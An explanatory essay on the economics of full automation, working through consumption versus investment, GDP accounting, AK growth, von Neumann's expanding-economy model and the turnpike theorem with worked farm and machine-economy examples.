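# When an automated economy optimizes its own expansion instead of human consumption

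## What production is for, and what full automation changes

An economy turns labour, machines, materials and land into goods and services. People consume part of this output, and the rest goes back into production as new machines, buildings and stocks. Economists have long asked how a society should divide output between the two. The question changes if machines can do all the work, including making more machines, because the economy could then expand without supporting any workers. It could grow fastest by putting everything it makes into further growth and leaving people nothing. No such economy exists today, but most of the terms needed to think about one already apply to a single farm.

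### A farmer's harvest

Suppose a farmer harvests 100 sacks of grain a year, and every sack she sows yields four at the next harvest. If she eats 75 sacks and sows 25, next year's harvest is again 100. The 75 sacks are her consumption, meaning goods and services that people use up for their own sake rather than to produce something else. The 25 sacks are investment, output that goes into the means of production. Her saving rate, the share of output she invests, is 25 percent. That only replaces the seed she sowed the year before, so she has to save more if she wants a larger harvest.

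Seed is a simple capital good, a produced thing that people use to produce other things. Ploughs, barns and data centres are also capital goods, and they last longer than one season. An intermediate good is used up in making another product, like the flour that a baker buys from a miller. Final human demand covers what people themselves buy or receive to consume, such as the loaf that a family eats, but not the baker's flour or oven. The distinction matters little in a village where nearly all the flour ends up as bread. It matters more in an economy where firms sell machines to other firms that make machines, perhaps with no consumer good at the end of the chain.

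If the farmer runs short of seed, a neighbour may lend her a sack in spring and take back 1.1 sacks after the harvest. The extra tenth is interest, at a rate of 10 percent a season. An interest rate is a price, the terms on which people can trade goods now for goods later. A discount rate is also given as a percentage per year, but it measures how much less weight a plan gives to later wellbeing. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, wellbeing 35 years from now counts about half as much as wellbeing today. A farmer who cares about next year exactly as much as this one has a discount rate of zero, but she may still owe her neighbour 10 percent interest.

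An extra sack of food can save a hungry household but barely matters to a rich one. Utility curvature, written η (eta), measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. In the usual formula, the value of an extra sack to a household that consumes c sacks is proportional to c to the power −η. Doubling a household's consumption therefore halves the value of an extra sack when η is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when η is 2.

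A farmer who cares only about eating may still have good reason to eat less now. If she sows five sacks of grain instead of eating them, she has 20 a year later. She could eat those 20, but if she keeps sowing, she has 80 the next year and 320 the year after. She faces the same choice at every harvest, and if she always sows the gains, she never eats them. Even if land never runs out, she has reason to eat some of the grain sooner, because later meals may count for less in her plan (the discount rate) and an extra sack is worth less to her once she is rich (η). The theory of optimal saving determines how much she should eat and how much she should sow.

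### GDP counts the seed and the bread together

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. In its simplest form, which Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use for their models, output is the sum Y = C + I, where C is consumption and I is investment. The capital stock then grows by I minus whatever wears out. A sack of seed adds as much to the total as a sack of food. Suppose the farmer settles on eating 70 sacks a year and sows all the rest, and suppose that she never runs short of land or help:

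| Year | Harvest | Eaten | Sown | Share eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 2 | 120 | 70 | 50 | 58% |
| 3 | 200 | 70 | 130 | 35% |
| 4 | 520 | 70 | 450 | 13% |

The farm's output grows by 20 percent, then 67 percent, then 160 percent, while the household eats exactly what it ate at the start. The growth figures accurately measure how much grain the farm produces. Anyone who made GDP the target of an automated economy would likewise be asking for production, whoever or whatever it served.

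The American accounts, compiled by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), work the same way but add entries for government spending and for exports minus imports. BEA's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2026) lists private investment at 17.7 percent of GDP in 2025, the latest full year, down from 18.6 percent in 2022. Household consumption was about 68 percent. That share is $20.96 trillion, the average of the quarterly figures in BEA's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026), divided by a GDP of $30.77 trillion, the sum of the entries in DBnomics' *Table 1.2.5. Gross Domestic Product by Major Type of Product* (2026), a copy of an official table. Government consumption and investment together were a little over 17 percent late in 2025 and 17.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the United States imports more than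 it exports, and the accounts subtract the difference.

These categories match the farmer's only roughly. Private investment includes new houses, which people live in, and government spending covers both teachers' salaries and warships. A high consumption share also doesn't mean that people are consuming a lot. In BEA's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), consumption reached 81.8 percent of GDP in 1932, after investment had collapsed during the Depression. By 1941, as the country armed itself, the share was down to 62.7 percent.

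Output can also grow faster than consumption in an ordinary quarter. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent after inflation in the first three months of 2026. Investment contributed 1.35 percentage points of that and consumer spending only 0.37, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q1 2026 GDP Third Estimate* (2026). Since consumer spending makes up about two thirds of GDP, this means it grew at an annual rate of roughly half a percent.

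In the third quarter, by contrast, consumer spending rose along with investment. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported for the Associated Press that business investment rose at a 12.7 percent annual rate, with investment in information processing equipment up 37.4 percent, while consumer spending rose 3.8 percent. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the growth estimate for the quarter to 4.3 percent, mainly because of upward revisions to investment and consumer spending. The AI investment boom also adds less to American GDP than the spending on it suggests. The economist James Hamilton pointed out in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that much of the money bought imported goods, which count as investment but not as American production. So far, then, the United States is investing heavily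 in AI while its households consume more.

### What full automation changes

Until now, production has needed workers. A farmer who wants to sow ten times as much land needs more workers, and they have to eat. Workers can't be manufactured to order, and a child takes most of two decades to become one. Wages were a cost of production, but most people also lived on them. Every large expansion therefore required some consumption, whether or not the people in charge cared about feeding anyone.

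Draught horses were once in a similar position. A farm that ploughed with horses had to set aside part of its land and crop to feed them. Tractors gradually replaced horses in American agriculture between 1910 and 1960, a case that Aghion and colleagues mention in passing, and farms no longer had to provide that feed. This illustrates how a whole category of consumption can stop being necessary to production in a few decades. We can infer little from it about what would happen to people, because horses owned no land and had no vote.

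Under full automation, machines and software can do every task in production, including making and running more machines. The economy can then produce every input it needs except natural resources. In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann modelled an economy that makes all its own inputs, and his model gives its maximum growth rate.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) model output as depending on capital, K, and labour, L. As long as machines and workers need each other, each additional machine raises output by less than the one before. The thousandth lathe in a workshop with ten workers adds almost nothing. With enough machines, output approaches BL, the number of workers times B, a measure of how much each worker can do. In the long run, output per person then grows only as fast as technology raises B, provided people save enough to keep workers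 equipped. Beyond that point, a higher saving rate permanently raises output per person, but it speeds up growth only until the economy reaches the higher level.

Without labour, the formula becomes Y = AK, where A is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. Ignoring wear and tear, an economy that invests a share s of its output has capital of K + sAK the next year, so capital and output both grow at the rate sA. If A is 0.3, for example, $100 of machines yields $30 of output a year. Investing 20 percent of output then gives growth of 6 percent a year, and investing 50 percent gives 15 percent. If people consume nothing, growth is 30 percent. Each percentage point of output moved from consumption to investment raises the growth rate, and the effect does not fade as it does when workers are scarce.

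This happens when machines become able to replace workers, not merely when machines improve. If AI raises A but production still needs people, Trammell and Korinek's framework predicts a modest gain in output and a larger share of income for workers, because workers remain the bottleneck.

An economy that is nearly automated may not behave like one that is fully automated. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, tasks are "weak links", meaning that every task is essential and the ones hardest to automate limit total output. In one case, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated every year. The share of tasks done by people approaches zero but never reaches it, and workers still end up with around two thirds of income because the few things they do are indispensable and expensive. On these assumptions, an economy with 99 percent of its tasks automated could still pay out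 most of its income as wages.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also treat tasks as complements but get harsher results. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. If human tasks have some maximum complexity, automation reaches the last one in finite time and wages collapse, however much people save. Wages can also collapse earlier if automation outpaces the supply of machines. So many workers then compete for the remaining human tasks that some have to do automated tasks alongside machines, for what a machine would earn. The economy then behaves much like Y = AK even before full automation. If a long enough tail of hard tasks remains, wages can rise forever. The disagreement is over how quickly the last human tasks disappear relative to how quickly machines accumulate. Aghion and colleagues concede that economists do not know enough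 about automation to settle this by assumption.

Korinek and Suh also point out that societies may choose to keep some jobs human, such as those of priests and judges. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even when machines can do everything. They add that where minerals or other fixed inputs run short, growth slows and can end in stagnation, with wages still collapsing. The formula Y = AK therefore describes an automated economy only while resources are plentiful.

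All of this is theory. Trammell and Korinek noted in 2023 that automation had not replaced all human labour, and it has not done so since. People still mine the ore, build the power stations and staff the chip factories that AI systems depend on.

### Three questions

Arguments about an economy that grows without feeding anyone often mix up three questions.

Nothing physical stops a farm from running without human consumption, since grain grows just as well when the whole harvest is replanted. Whether markets, with their prices, debts and profits, could also keep going depends on how they function, not on anyone's values. A common intuition is that they could not, because firms need customers and would stop producing once people could no longer buy.

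Whether a planner who cares about people would still reinvest nearly everything depends on the planner's values, expressed in the discount rate and η, and on how productive the machines are. The farmer who lets five sacks become 320 may be doing so entirely for the sake of later meals. While she postpones consumption, her output figures look the same as those of a farm that will never feed anybody.

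Competition between owners could shift an economy from consumption toward expansion without anyone choosing that outcome. Imagine two farms that each bring in 100 sacks of grain. One family eats 70 percent of every harvest and the other eats 10 percent. Both sow the rest and get four sacks for each one they sow. The first family's harvest grows by 20 percent a year, while the second family's grows 3.6-fold. After five years the thrifty family brings in more than 99 percent of all the grain, and the share of the combined harvest that anyone eats has fallen from 40 percent to about 10 percent, even though neither family changed its habits or made a decision about the village as a whole. Real owners also face taxes, theft, bad luck and heirs with different habits, any of which could break the pattern.

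A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. An economy of machines trading with machines might be workable even if no planner who cared about people would choose it. Competition might produce it even if every owner would prefer that more of the output go to people. The remedies also differ, because giving a planner a better objective would not restrain rival owners, and taxing owners would not help if the planner puts too little weight on people who are alive now.

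## The fastest an economy can grow: von Neumann's model

If the farmer sows every sack she harvests, her harvest quadruples each year, which is the fastest it can grow. This limit is easy to find because her farm makes one good in one way. In a larger economy, steel goes into machines, miners use the machines to dig ore, and smelters turn the ore into more steel. Firms can also make most goods by several methods, so the fastest way to expand is not obvious. Von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy can grow when everything beyond bare necessities goes back into production. He presented his paper at Princeton in the winter of 1932 and published it in German a few years later. Most economists know it from the English version, von Neumann (1945), *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*.

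Von Neumann came to economics as an outsider. His friend, the economist Nicholas Kaldor, recommended a standard text, and von Neumann then looked at the equations of Léon Walras, the founder of general equilibrium theory. Kurz and Salvadori (2004) recount in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu* that he told Kaldor these equations gave no genuine solution, since they could produce negative prices as easily as positive ones. His own model rules out negative prices and uses inequalities instead of equations.

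### Processes, intensities and the growth factor

A process, in von Neumann's sense, is a recipe. It lists the goods that go in at the start of a period and the goods that come out at the end. Take an economy with only two goods, machines and rations, where a ration is a bundle of necessities for workers. The workers who tend one machine eat w rations per period. With the machine they can either build half of another machine or make one ration. If w is 0.2, the two processes look like this:

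| Process | Machines in | Rations in | Machines out | Rations out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building machines | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Making rations | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The machine appears on both sides because it survives the period. Von Neumann handled wear and tear by counting a used machine as a different good from a new one, so a process might take in a new lorry and put out a one-year-old lorry along with its other products. Production that takes several periods becomes a chain of one-period processes with half-finished goods in between. *An infinite-dimensional extension of the von Neumann model* (Murakami, 2023) reports that the economist Michio Morishima called this treatment of capital goods the "von Neumann revolution". One advantage is that the solution determines when firms scrap a machine. If every process that uses a ten-year-old lorry makes a loss, firms discard the lorry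 even though it still runs. *Extensions of von Neumann's Theory of Economic Growth* (Vagliasindi, 1991) contrasts this with theories that assume firms keep capital goods until they wear out.

The intensity of a process is the scale at which the economy runs it. If 600 machines build machines and 400 make rations, the intensities are 600 and 400. Von Neumann assumed constant returns to scale, so doubling a process's intensity doubles all its inputs and outputs. He looked for balanced growth, in which all intensities rise by the same factor each period, so their proportions stay fixed. He called this factor α (alpha). An α of 1.2 means growth of 20 percent per period.

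Each period's output has to supply the next period's inputs, so the economy can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing good. With 600 machines building more machines and 400 making rations, the number of machines grows from 1,000 to 1,300, a factor of 1.3, while rations grow from 200 to 400, a factor of 2. Some of these rations are useless, since there aren't enough machines for the extra workers they could feed. Moving some machines from making rations to building machines would speed up growth.

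The economy grows fastest when it divides its machines so that nothing is left over. If a share z of the machines makes rations, the stock of machines grows by the factor α = 1 + 0.5(1 − z). The rations are just enough for the next period's workers when z = 0.2α. Solving the two equations gives α = 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36, and z is about 27 percent. Of 1,000 machines, 273 make rations and 727 build machines. A period later there are 1,364 machines and 273 rations, exactly enough for the workers on those machines. No division of the machines can sustain faster growth, so about 36 percent per period is the economy's maximal growth rate, also called the von Neumann rate. The proportions that achieve it are called the von Neumann ray.

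### Free goods and idle processes

So far the calculation has involved no money. Von Neumann added a price for each good and an interest factor β (beta), which is 1 plus the interest rate per period. Let process i use the quantity aᵢⱼ of good j and produce the quantity bᵢⱼ, let xᵢ be its intensity, and let yⱼ be the price of good j. No quantity or price may be negative. The conditions are then:

Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ α Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ for every good j, and yⱼ = 0 wherever the left side is larger.

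Σⱼ bᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ β Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ for every process i, and xᵢ = 0 wherever the left side is smaller.

The first line requires the economy to produce at least α times as much of each good as it used up, and a good in surplus is free. The second line requires that no process earn more than its costs plus interest, because competition would push up prices or the interest rate until the extra profit was gone. Nobody runs a process that earns less, because it would make a loss. Zalai (2003), in *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium*, calls the condition on surplus goods the Rule of Free Goods and the condition on loss-making processes the Rule of Idle Activities.

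In the machine economy, a ration must cost half as much as a machine, since workers can use a machine for one period to make either a ration or half a machine. Suppose a machine costs $1,000 and a ration $500. A machine and its workers' food cost $1,100 at the start of the period. At the end, the machine and what the workers made with it are worth $1,500 either way. The interest factor is 1,500/1,100, or 1.36, the same as the growth factor.

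Neither rule matters here, because both goods are scarce and both processes break even. Both rules matter if the workers on each machine eat 1.25 rations. Even with every machine making rations, the economy produces only 1 ration for every 1.25 eaten, and it shrinks by 20 percent per period. It has more machines than it can feed workers to run, so machines are free, and building them stops because it brings in no revenue. Von Neumann accepted that α could fall below 1, since the available processes might be unproductive.

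### Why growth equals interest, and why a solution exists

The two rules imply that α and β are equal. If we multiply each good's inequality by its price and add up the results, the surpluses drop out because any good whose output exceeds requirements has a price of zero. The value of all output is therefore exactly α times the value of all inputs. If we instead multiply each process's inequality by its intensity and add up the results, the loss-making processes drop out because their intensity is zero, and the value of all output is exactly β times the value of all inputs. So α and β must be equal as long as the inputs have any value.

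The owners of capital put all the interest they earn back into production, so capital grows at the rate of interest. If they spent part of the interest on consumption, the growth rate would fall below the interest rate.

The same prices also imply that no other plan can grow faster. At these prices, no process or combination of processes can turn a dollar's worth of inputs into more than β dollars' worth of output. A plan that increased every good by a factor larger than β would have to exceed that limit. Von Neumann therefore described β as both the highest expansion factor that is technically possible, whatever the prices, and the lowest interest factor at which some set of prices leaves no process with an extra profit.

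Von Neumann still had to prove that suitable intensities and prices exist. He noted that his model has as many conditions as unknowns, but this doesn't guarantee a solution when the conditions are inequalities. His proof generalized Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a theorem in topology. The result is easier to see using game theory. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* describes a contest between a producer, who wants to maximize growth, and competition, which minimizes profit. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* turns this contest into a method of calculation.

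For a given target growth factor, γ, a producer chooses how to divide the machines between processes, and an opponent then chooses the prices. The producer's score is the value of the output minus γ times the value of the inputs. With w at 0.2 and a target of 1.2, a producer who puts 64 percent of the machines to building ends up with 0.12 units per machine more than the target requires of both machines and rations, so the score is positive whatever the prices. With a target of 1.5, even the best division leaves a shortfall of 0.1 units of each good, and the score is negative. The score falls smoothly as the target rises, and here it reaches zero at 1.36. At that target, the producer can just supply every input and the opponent can find prices at which no process makes an extra profit, which are von Neumann's two sets of conditions. A computer can find this target by repeatedly halving the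 range of possible values. QuantEcon does this for an economy with three processes and four goods, and gets a growth factor of about 1.26 and a price of zero for one good.

### People as an input

Von Neumann's model counts workers' consumption as an input to production, like fuel and raw materials. Kurz and Salvadori trace this treatment to the classical economists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, who regarded wages as part of the capital that an owner had to advance before there was anything to sell. James Mill, for example, listed the labourer's food among the agents of production, together with tools and raw materials. In von Neumann's model, workers get only what they need to live on, while owners consume nothing and put all other income back into production. Kurz and Salvadori call these owners "mere investing machines", a phrase they borrow from the economist Kelvin Lancaster.

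Other economists went further and treated labour as a product that households make from rations. Vagliasindi traces the idea to David Champernowne, who wrote a commentary accompanying the English version of the paper. Morishima objected that the idea treated homes as pigsties, where families would breed and feed workers for as long as it was profitable.

Growth in this economy still benefits people. The number of workers rises in step with the number of machines, and each worker eats as much as before. In defending the model, Zalai writes that accumulation allows an expanding population to keep the same standard of living, and he asks what other purpose accumulation could serve if consumption per head never rises.

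How much the workers eat also determines how fast the economy can grow. For any w between 0 and 1, the growth factor is 1.5/(1 + 0.5w):

| Rations eaten per machine (w) | Growth and interest factor | Machines making rations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1.36 | 27% |
| 0 | 1.50 | 0% |

In the top row, workers consume everything the economy makes beyond what it needs to replace used-up inputs, so it does not grow. Each cut in rations raises both the growth rate and the interest rate, because wages are a cost. Zalai expects any sensible version of the model to contain this trade-off between consumption and growth, whatever the extra consumption consists of.

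The bottom row shows full automation. Machines no longer need workers to tend them, so w is zero, the growth factor is 1.5, and no rations are made or eaten. Starting from 1,000 machines, the economy has about 57,700 after ten periods, compared with about 22,200 when w is 0.2. In the slower economy, workers' consumption rises over that time from 200 rations per period to about 4,400. Machines in the automated economy could still make rations, each in place of half a machine, as before, but rations no longer help to produce anything, so making them would only slow growth.

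Zalai argues that economists should rule out any solution in which the value of consumption is zero. He calls such solutions "mathematical artefacts" because no economy could sustain one for any length of time. That is a good reason if production needs workers, as he assumes. When w is zero, the solution can last as long as the machines keep running.

### When the economy can split in two

Von Neumann's proof assumes that every process either uses or produces some quantity, however small, of every good. He needed this assumption to keep the economy from breaking up into disconnected parts. Murakami, like others before him, regards it as highly restrictive, since even a steel mill would have to use or produce a little perfume. Vagliasindi points out that the assumption might hold if every process employs workers and workers consume most goods, because most goods then enter every process through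 the workers' consumption. An economy that no longer needs workers loses this link. In the machine economy with w at zero, building machines neither uses nor produces rations, so von Neumann's assumption fails.

Kemeny, Morgenstern and Thompson (1956) introduced the standard repair in *A Generalization of the von Neumann Model of an Expanding Economy*. As Zalai explains it, they require only that every process use at least one good and that at least one process produce each good. They also require total output to have a positive value, which excludes solutions in which everything the economy produces is free. Their proof is simpler and needs no fixed-point theorem. The workerless machine economy meets all these conditions, and its only growth factor is 1.5.

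Other economies can have several growth factors under the weaker conditions. Suppose that each machine yields 1.5 machines, as before, and each sack of grain sown on separate land yields 1.1 sacks. Neither process uses the other's product. In one solution, growth and interest are 50 percent. A farm that returns 10 percent makes a loss at that interest rate, so nobody sows, and the economy consists entirely of machines. In another solution, growth and interest are 10 percent. Grain has a price, while machines multiply faster than the rest of the economy and are free. The proof that no plan can beat the interest factor fails in the second solution because it requires inputs with a positive value, and the machines are worth nothing.

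QuantEcon gives the general result that there can be only a finite number of such growth factors, and that each belongs to a self-contained part of the economy that can expand on its own. Zalai doubts that multiple solutions have any economic relevance, and he is probably right for an economy with workers in every process. Multiple solutions are more plausible in an automated economy, because a group of industries that makes all its own inputs and has no workers to feed is self-contained in this sense.

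### Owners who consume

If machines need no workers, people can still eat if they own machines and spend some of the profit. Von Neumann excluded this by assumption, and Morishima put it back in 1960. HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* sets out the derivation. Let r be the interest rate, which is also the rate of profit on capital, and let owners spend a share c of their profit on consumption. Each dollar of capital produces 1 + r dollars' worth of output. Of this, cr goes to the owners' consumption. The rest has to supply next period's inputs, which are worth 1 + g dollars if the economy grows at the rate g. So 1 + r = 1 + g + cr, which gives

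g = (1 − c)r.

Growth equals the interest rate times the share of profit that owners save. The two rates are equal only if owners consume nothing.

In the earlier economy with w at 0.2 and 1,000 machines, a ration is worth half a machine, so the machines and the workers' 200 rations are together worth 1,100 machines. Profit at 36 percent comes to 400 machines. If the owners spend half of it on rations, they get 400 rations per period. About 64 percent of the machines then make rations, up from 27 percent, and growth falls to 18 percent while the interest rate stays at 36 percent. If the owners spend all their profit, growth stops, but capital still earns 36 percent.

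By contrast, raising workers' pay, w, from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts both the interest rate and the growth rate from 36 to 20 percent, because workers' rations are a cost of running a machine. The owners' consumption is not a cost of production. As Zalai notes, it leaves prices and the rate of profit unchanged, so we can't tell from the return on a machine how much of the profit its owner consumes and how much is reinvested.

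In the workerless economy, the interest rate is 50 percent. Owners who save 80 percent of their profit get growth of 40 percent, and a fifth of the machines make rations. The growth rate follows the same formula, sA, as in the automated economy described earlier, with the interest rate in place of A. All human consumption now depends on how much of their profit the owners spend and on who the owners are, and von Neumann's model does not determine who they are.

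### Whether it is good economics

The model had a mixed reception. In 1938 or 1939, Joseph Schumpeter asked the economist Richard Goodwin to report on the paper, and Goodwin dismissed it as "no more than a piece of mathematical ingenuity". He later called this dismissal the greatest intellectual mistake of his career, in a passage reproduced on HET Website. In a commentary reprinted as *A Note on J. von Neumann's Article* (1971), Champernowne wrote that the paper's greatest merit was the elegance of its mathematics. He thought economists should read it too, because it dealt with several questions together that they had usually studied separately.

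Tjalling Koopmans was harsher. Zalai reports that at a 1974 conference in Warsaw, Koopmans praised the paper's new methods but said its enormous influence proved that a paper could make great contributions while being "not very good economics".

Kurz and Salvadori reply that Koopmans judged the paper by the standards of neoclassical economics, which starts from consumers' preferences and given stocks of scarce resources. Von Neumann, like the classical economists, studied how goods reproduce one another. Zalai adds that von Neumann never offered the model as a full description of a real economy. Both replies help explain why von Neumann made his assumptions, but whether they hold is a separate question that has to be decided for each one.

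Von Neumann assumed that land and other natural resources "can be expanded in unlimited quantities". Kurz and Salvadori stress that this assumption still allows production to need resources. Land can be essential and still be free if it is plentiful, as air is. They quote an 1814 letter in which David Ricardo considered the same case and wrote that profits would never fall if every addition to capital came with a fresh piece of fertile land.

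This growth rate depends heavily on that assumption. If every process needs an acre of land, land enters the tables as a good of which one acre goes in and one acre comes out. Land then grows by a factor of exactly 1, and since no economy can keep growing faster than its slowest essential input, α cannot exceed 1. The machine economy's 50 percent growth rate therefore applies only until land or some other resource runs out. The model does not determine how long that takes, or whether a period is a month or a decade.

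Constant returns to scale depend largely on the same assumption. A firm that can copy a factory together with its site, power supply and ore can expect twice the output. If the second site is worse or the ore is poorer, it will get less, and von Neumann's rate will be too high. The rate will be too low where large plants are more efficient than small ones.

He made the same assumption about labour, where it is even harder to defend. In the machine economy with w at 0.2, the number of workers has to grow by 36 percent every period. Kurz and Salvadori explain that the classical economists expected population to keep pace with capital as long as wages covered subsistence, but if a period is a year, no human population could grow nearly that fast. A fully automated economy doesn't need this assumption because it has no workers, so in this respect von Neumann's model fits it better than it fits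 any economy that has existed.

Vagliasindi lists two more simplifications. The first is that there is no technical progress, so the economy grows only by making more of the same goods in the same ways. This makes the von Neumann rate a cautious figure, because a new process can raise it but never lower it, since a process that doesn't help can go unused. The second is that there is no consumer choice. Workers eat a fixed ration, owners eat nothing, and nobody chooses between eating more now and having more machines later. The model therefore gives no reason to want the economy to grow at its fastest possible rate.

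Von Neumann described balanced growth without explaining how an economy would get there. In *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (2019), the mathematician Charles Peskin models the economy from one market day to the next. His model does not distinguish between producers and consumers. The operators of each process sell its output and spend all the revenue on inputs for the next period, so a process whose revenue is 1.4 times the cost of its inputs grows by a factor of 1.4. Peskin expects productive processes to crowd out unproductive ones, but he leaves open whether the economy would settle into balanced growth, cycle or behave chaotically. More is known about an economy that follows a plan, because the turnpike theorem shows that efficient long plans stay close to the von Neumann ray for most of their course.

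## Why long plans build machines first: the turnpike theorem

Von Neumann's model does not explain why anyone would want maximal growth. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow offered a reason in their book *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958). They imagined a planner who starts with given stocks of goods and wants as much as possible of a chosen mix of goods at a distant date. Whatever the mix, the best long plan first moves the economy toward the von Neumann ray, the proportions at which it grows fastest. The plan then keeps the economy near the ray for most of the time and turns toward the chosen mix only at the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem.

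A turnpike is an American toll road. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, reproduce the passage behind the name, which compares maximal growth to "a turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads". Drivers making a long trip take the turnpike even if it means a detour at both ends. For a short trip between two villages far from the turnpike, the minor roads may be quicker. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, note that Samuelson had implicitly conjectured such theorems as early as 1949. The 1958 proof covered an economy with two goods and was not quite complete.

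### Radner's proof

Roy Radner published a more general proof in 1961, reprinted as Radner (1973), *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal*. His planner cares only about the stocks at the final date. Radner showed that the best plan can be off the ray for only a limited number of periods, and that this limit is the same whether the plan lasts 20 periods or 2,000.

The proof starts by valuing all stocks at von Neumann's prices. Let V be the value of the initial stocks, α the maximal growth factor and T the number of periods. At these prices, the total value of the stocks can grow by a factor of at most α per period, so the final stocks are worth at most αᵀV.

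An economy that leaves the ray falls short of this maximum. Radner assumed that the value of the stocks grows by the full factor α only under the ray's combination of processes. For any distance from the ray, however small, there is a number δ (delta), smaller than 1, such that this value grows by a factor of at most δα in each period the economy spends farther than that from the ray. If it spends n periods that far away, the final stocks are worth at most δⁿαᵀV.

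The planner also has a simple alternative. She can throw away whatever part of the initial stocks doesn't fit the ray's proportions and let the rest grow at the maximal rate for all T periods. Let S be the score that her goal would give to the part she keeps. Radner assumed that doubling all the final stocks doubles the score, so the alternative scores αᵀS, and the best plan must do at least as well. If we choose the units so that no stock's score exceeds its value, then

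αᵀS ≤ δⁿαᵀV.

The growth over the whole plan, αᵀ, cancels out, leaving δⁿ ≥ S/V, or n ≤ ln(V/S) / ln(1/δ). This limit on n does not depend on the length of the plan. If S is half of V and each period away from the ray reduces the value by at least 10 percent, the economy can spend at most six periods away from it.

### The most rations in period ten

In the workerless machine economy, a machine can either build half of another machine or make one ration each period. The von Neumann ray consists of machines alone. Suppose a planner starts with one machine and wants as many rations as possible at the end of period ten. Neither process stores rations, so any she makes before period ten will have spoiled by then.

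She builds machines for nine periods and ends up with 1.5⁹, or about 38.4. In the tenth period they all make rations, producing about 38. Nobody gets any rations before then. If she had also used all her machines to make rations in one of the first nine periods, output in the tenth period would have fallen by a third, to 25.6. Two such periods would have cut it to 17.1.

Radner's argument needs a small change here. A planner who stayed on the ray to the very end would have no rations, so the alternative plan must leave the ray in the last period. Leaving it reduces the result by a fixed fraction, so the number of exceptional periods still has a limit that does not depend on the plan's length.

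If rations could be stored, the planner would start making them slightly earlier. She could build machines for seven periods and make rations for three, or build for eight and make rations for two, and would have about 51 rations either way. A plan of 100 periods would also end with two or three periods of making rations. But if she had only one or two periods, she would make only rations, like the driver who stays on the minor roads.

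A planner who wanted machines in period ten would do the same things for the first nine periods, then keep building and finish with 57.7 machines and no rations. Before period ten, an observer could not tell which of the two goals the planner had.

If production needs workers, even a planner who wants only machines has to feed people throughout the plan. Suppose each machine needs 0.2 rations per period for its workers, and the economy starts with 1,000 machines and 200 rations. A planner who wants only machines at the end of period ten still has about 27 percent of her machines making rations in each of the first nine periods, and she finishes with about 24,500 machines. A planner who wants only rations also follows the ray for nine periods and finishes with about 16,300 rations, whereas if production needed no workers she would feed nobody until the end.

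The turnpike theorem therefore describes how to reach a goal and does not favour machines over people. Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow called the fastest-growing mix of capital only "temporarily optimal". In the workerless economy, people go hungry for nine periods because the goal gives no weight to anything before the final date and the fastest way to reach it no longer requires feeding anyone.

The same neglect appears in the plan's shadow prices, which measure the value of goods by what they help to produce. One machine at the start is worth 38.4 final rations. A ration in period three is worth nothing, since it produces nothing and spoils before period ten. Tsukui (1966), in *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System*, proved that such prices also show turnpike behaviour over a long plan in a planning model with many industries, with von Neumann's prices as the turnpike.

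The outcome of a final-date goal also depends on whether the date stays fixed. Suppose the planner always aims to have as many rations as possible ten periods from now, and draws up a new plan every period. Each plan begins with building machines, and she carries out only that first step before planning again, so she never makes any rations.

Engineers often plan this way deliberately. Faulwasser and Grüne describe the method, model predictive control, in which a computer solves a problem over a limited horizon, carries out the first part of the solution and then solves the problem again from the new position. Under suitable conditions the results are close to the best possible, but those conditions concern goals that count losses or gains along the way. If the reward comes only at a final date that keeps receding, the method can postpone it for ever.

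### When consumption counts at every date

Most theories of saving judge a plan by what people consume along the way. Cass (1966), in *Optimum Growth in an Aggregative Model of Capital Accumulation*, proved a turnpike theorem for plans that maximize the welfare people get from consumption over a finite period. The economy again spends most of a long plan near one path, but here the path is a steady state chosen for the sake of consumption, a version of the golden rule that can allow for a discount rate.

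The farmer can illustrate this if her land is limited. Suppose that sowing s sacks now yields 20√s sacks. Sowing 25 still brings in 100, as it did before, but sowing 100 brings in only 200. The most she can eat every year for ever is 100 sacks, from a harvest of 200. Suppose also that her discount rate is zero, that η is 1 and that she starts with a harvest of 50. She plans for ten harvests and doesn't care what is left after the last one. Her best plan is:

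| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 50 | 100 | 141 | 168 | 182 | 189 | 192 | 189 | 180 | 155 |
| Eaten | 25 | 50 | 71 | 85 | 93 | 98 | 102 | 108 | 120 | 155 |

She eats half of even the first harvest, which is small. Her consumption then rises toward 100 sacks, and at the end she eats the seed as well. She eats between 98 and 102 sacks every year from the 8th to the 25th if she plans for 30 years, and from the 8th to the 45th if she plans for 50. In both cases, only 12 years fall outside that range.

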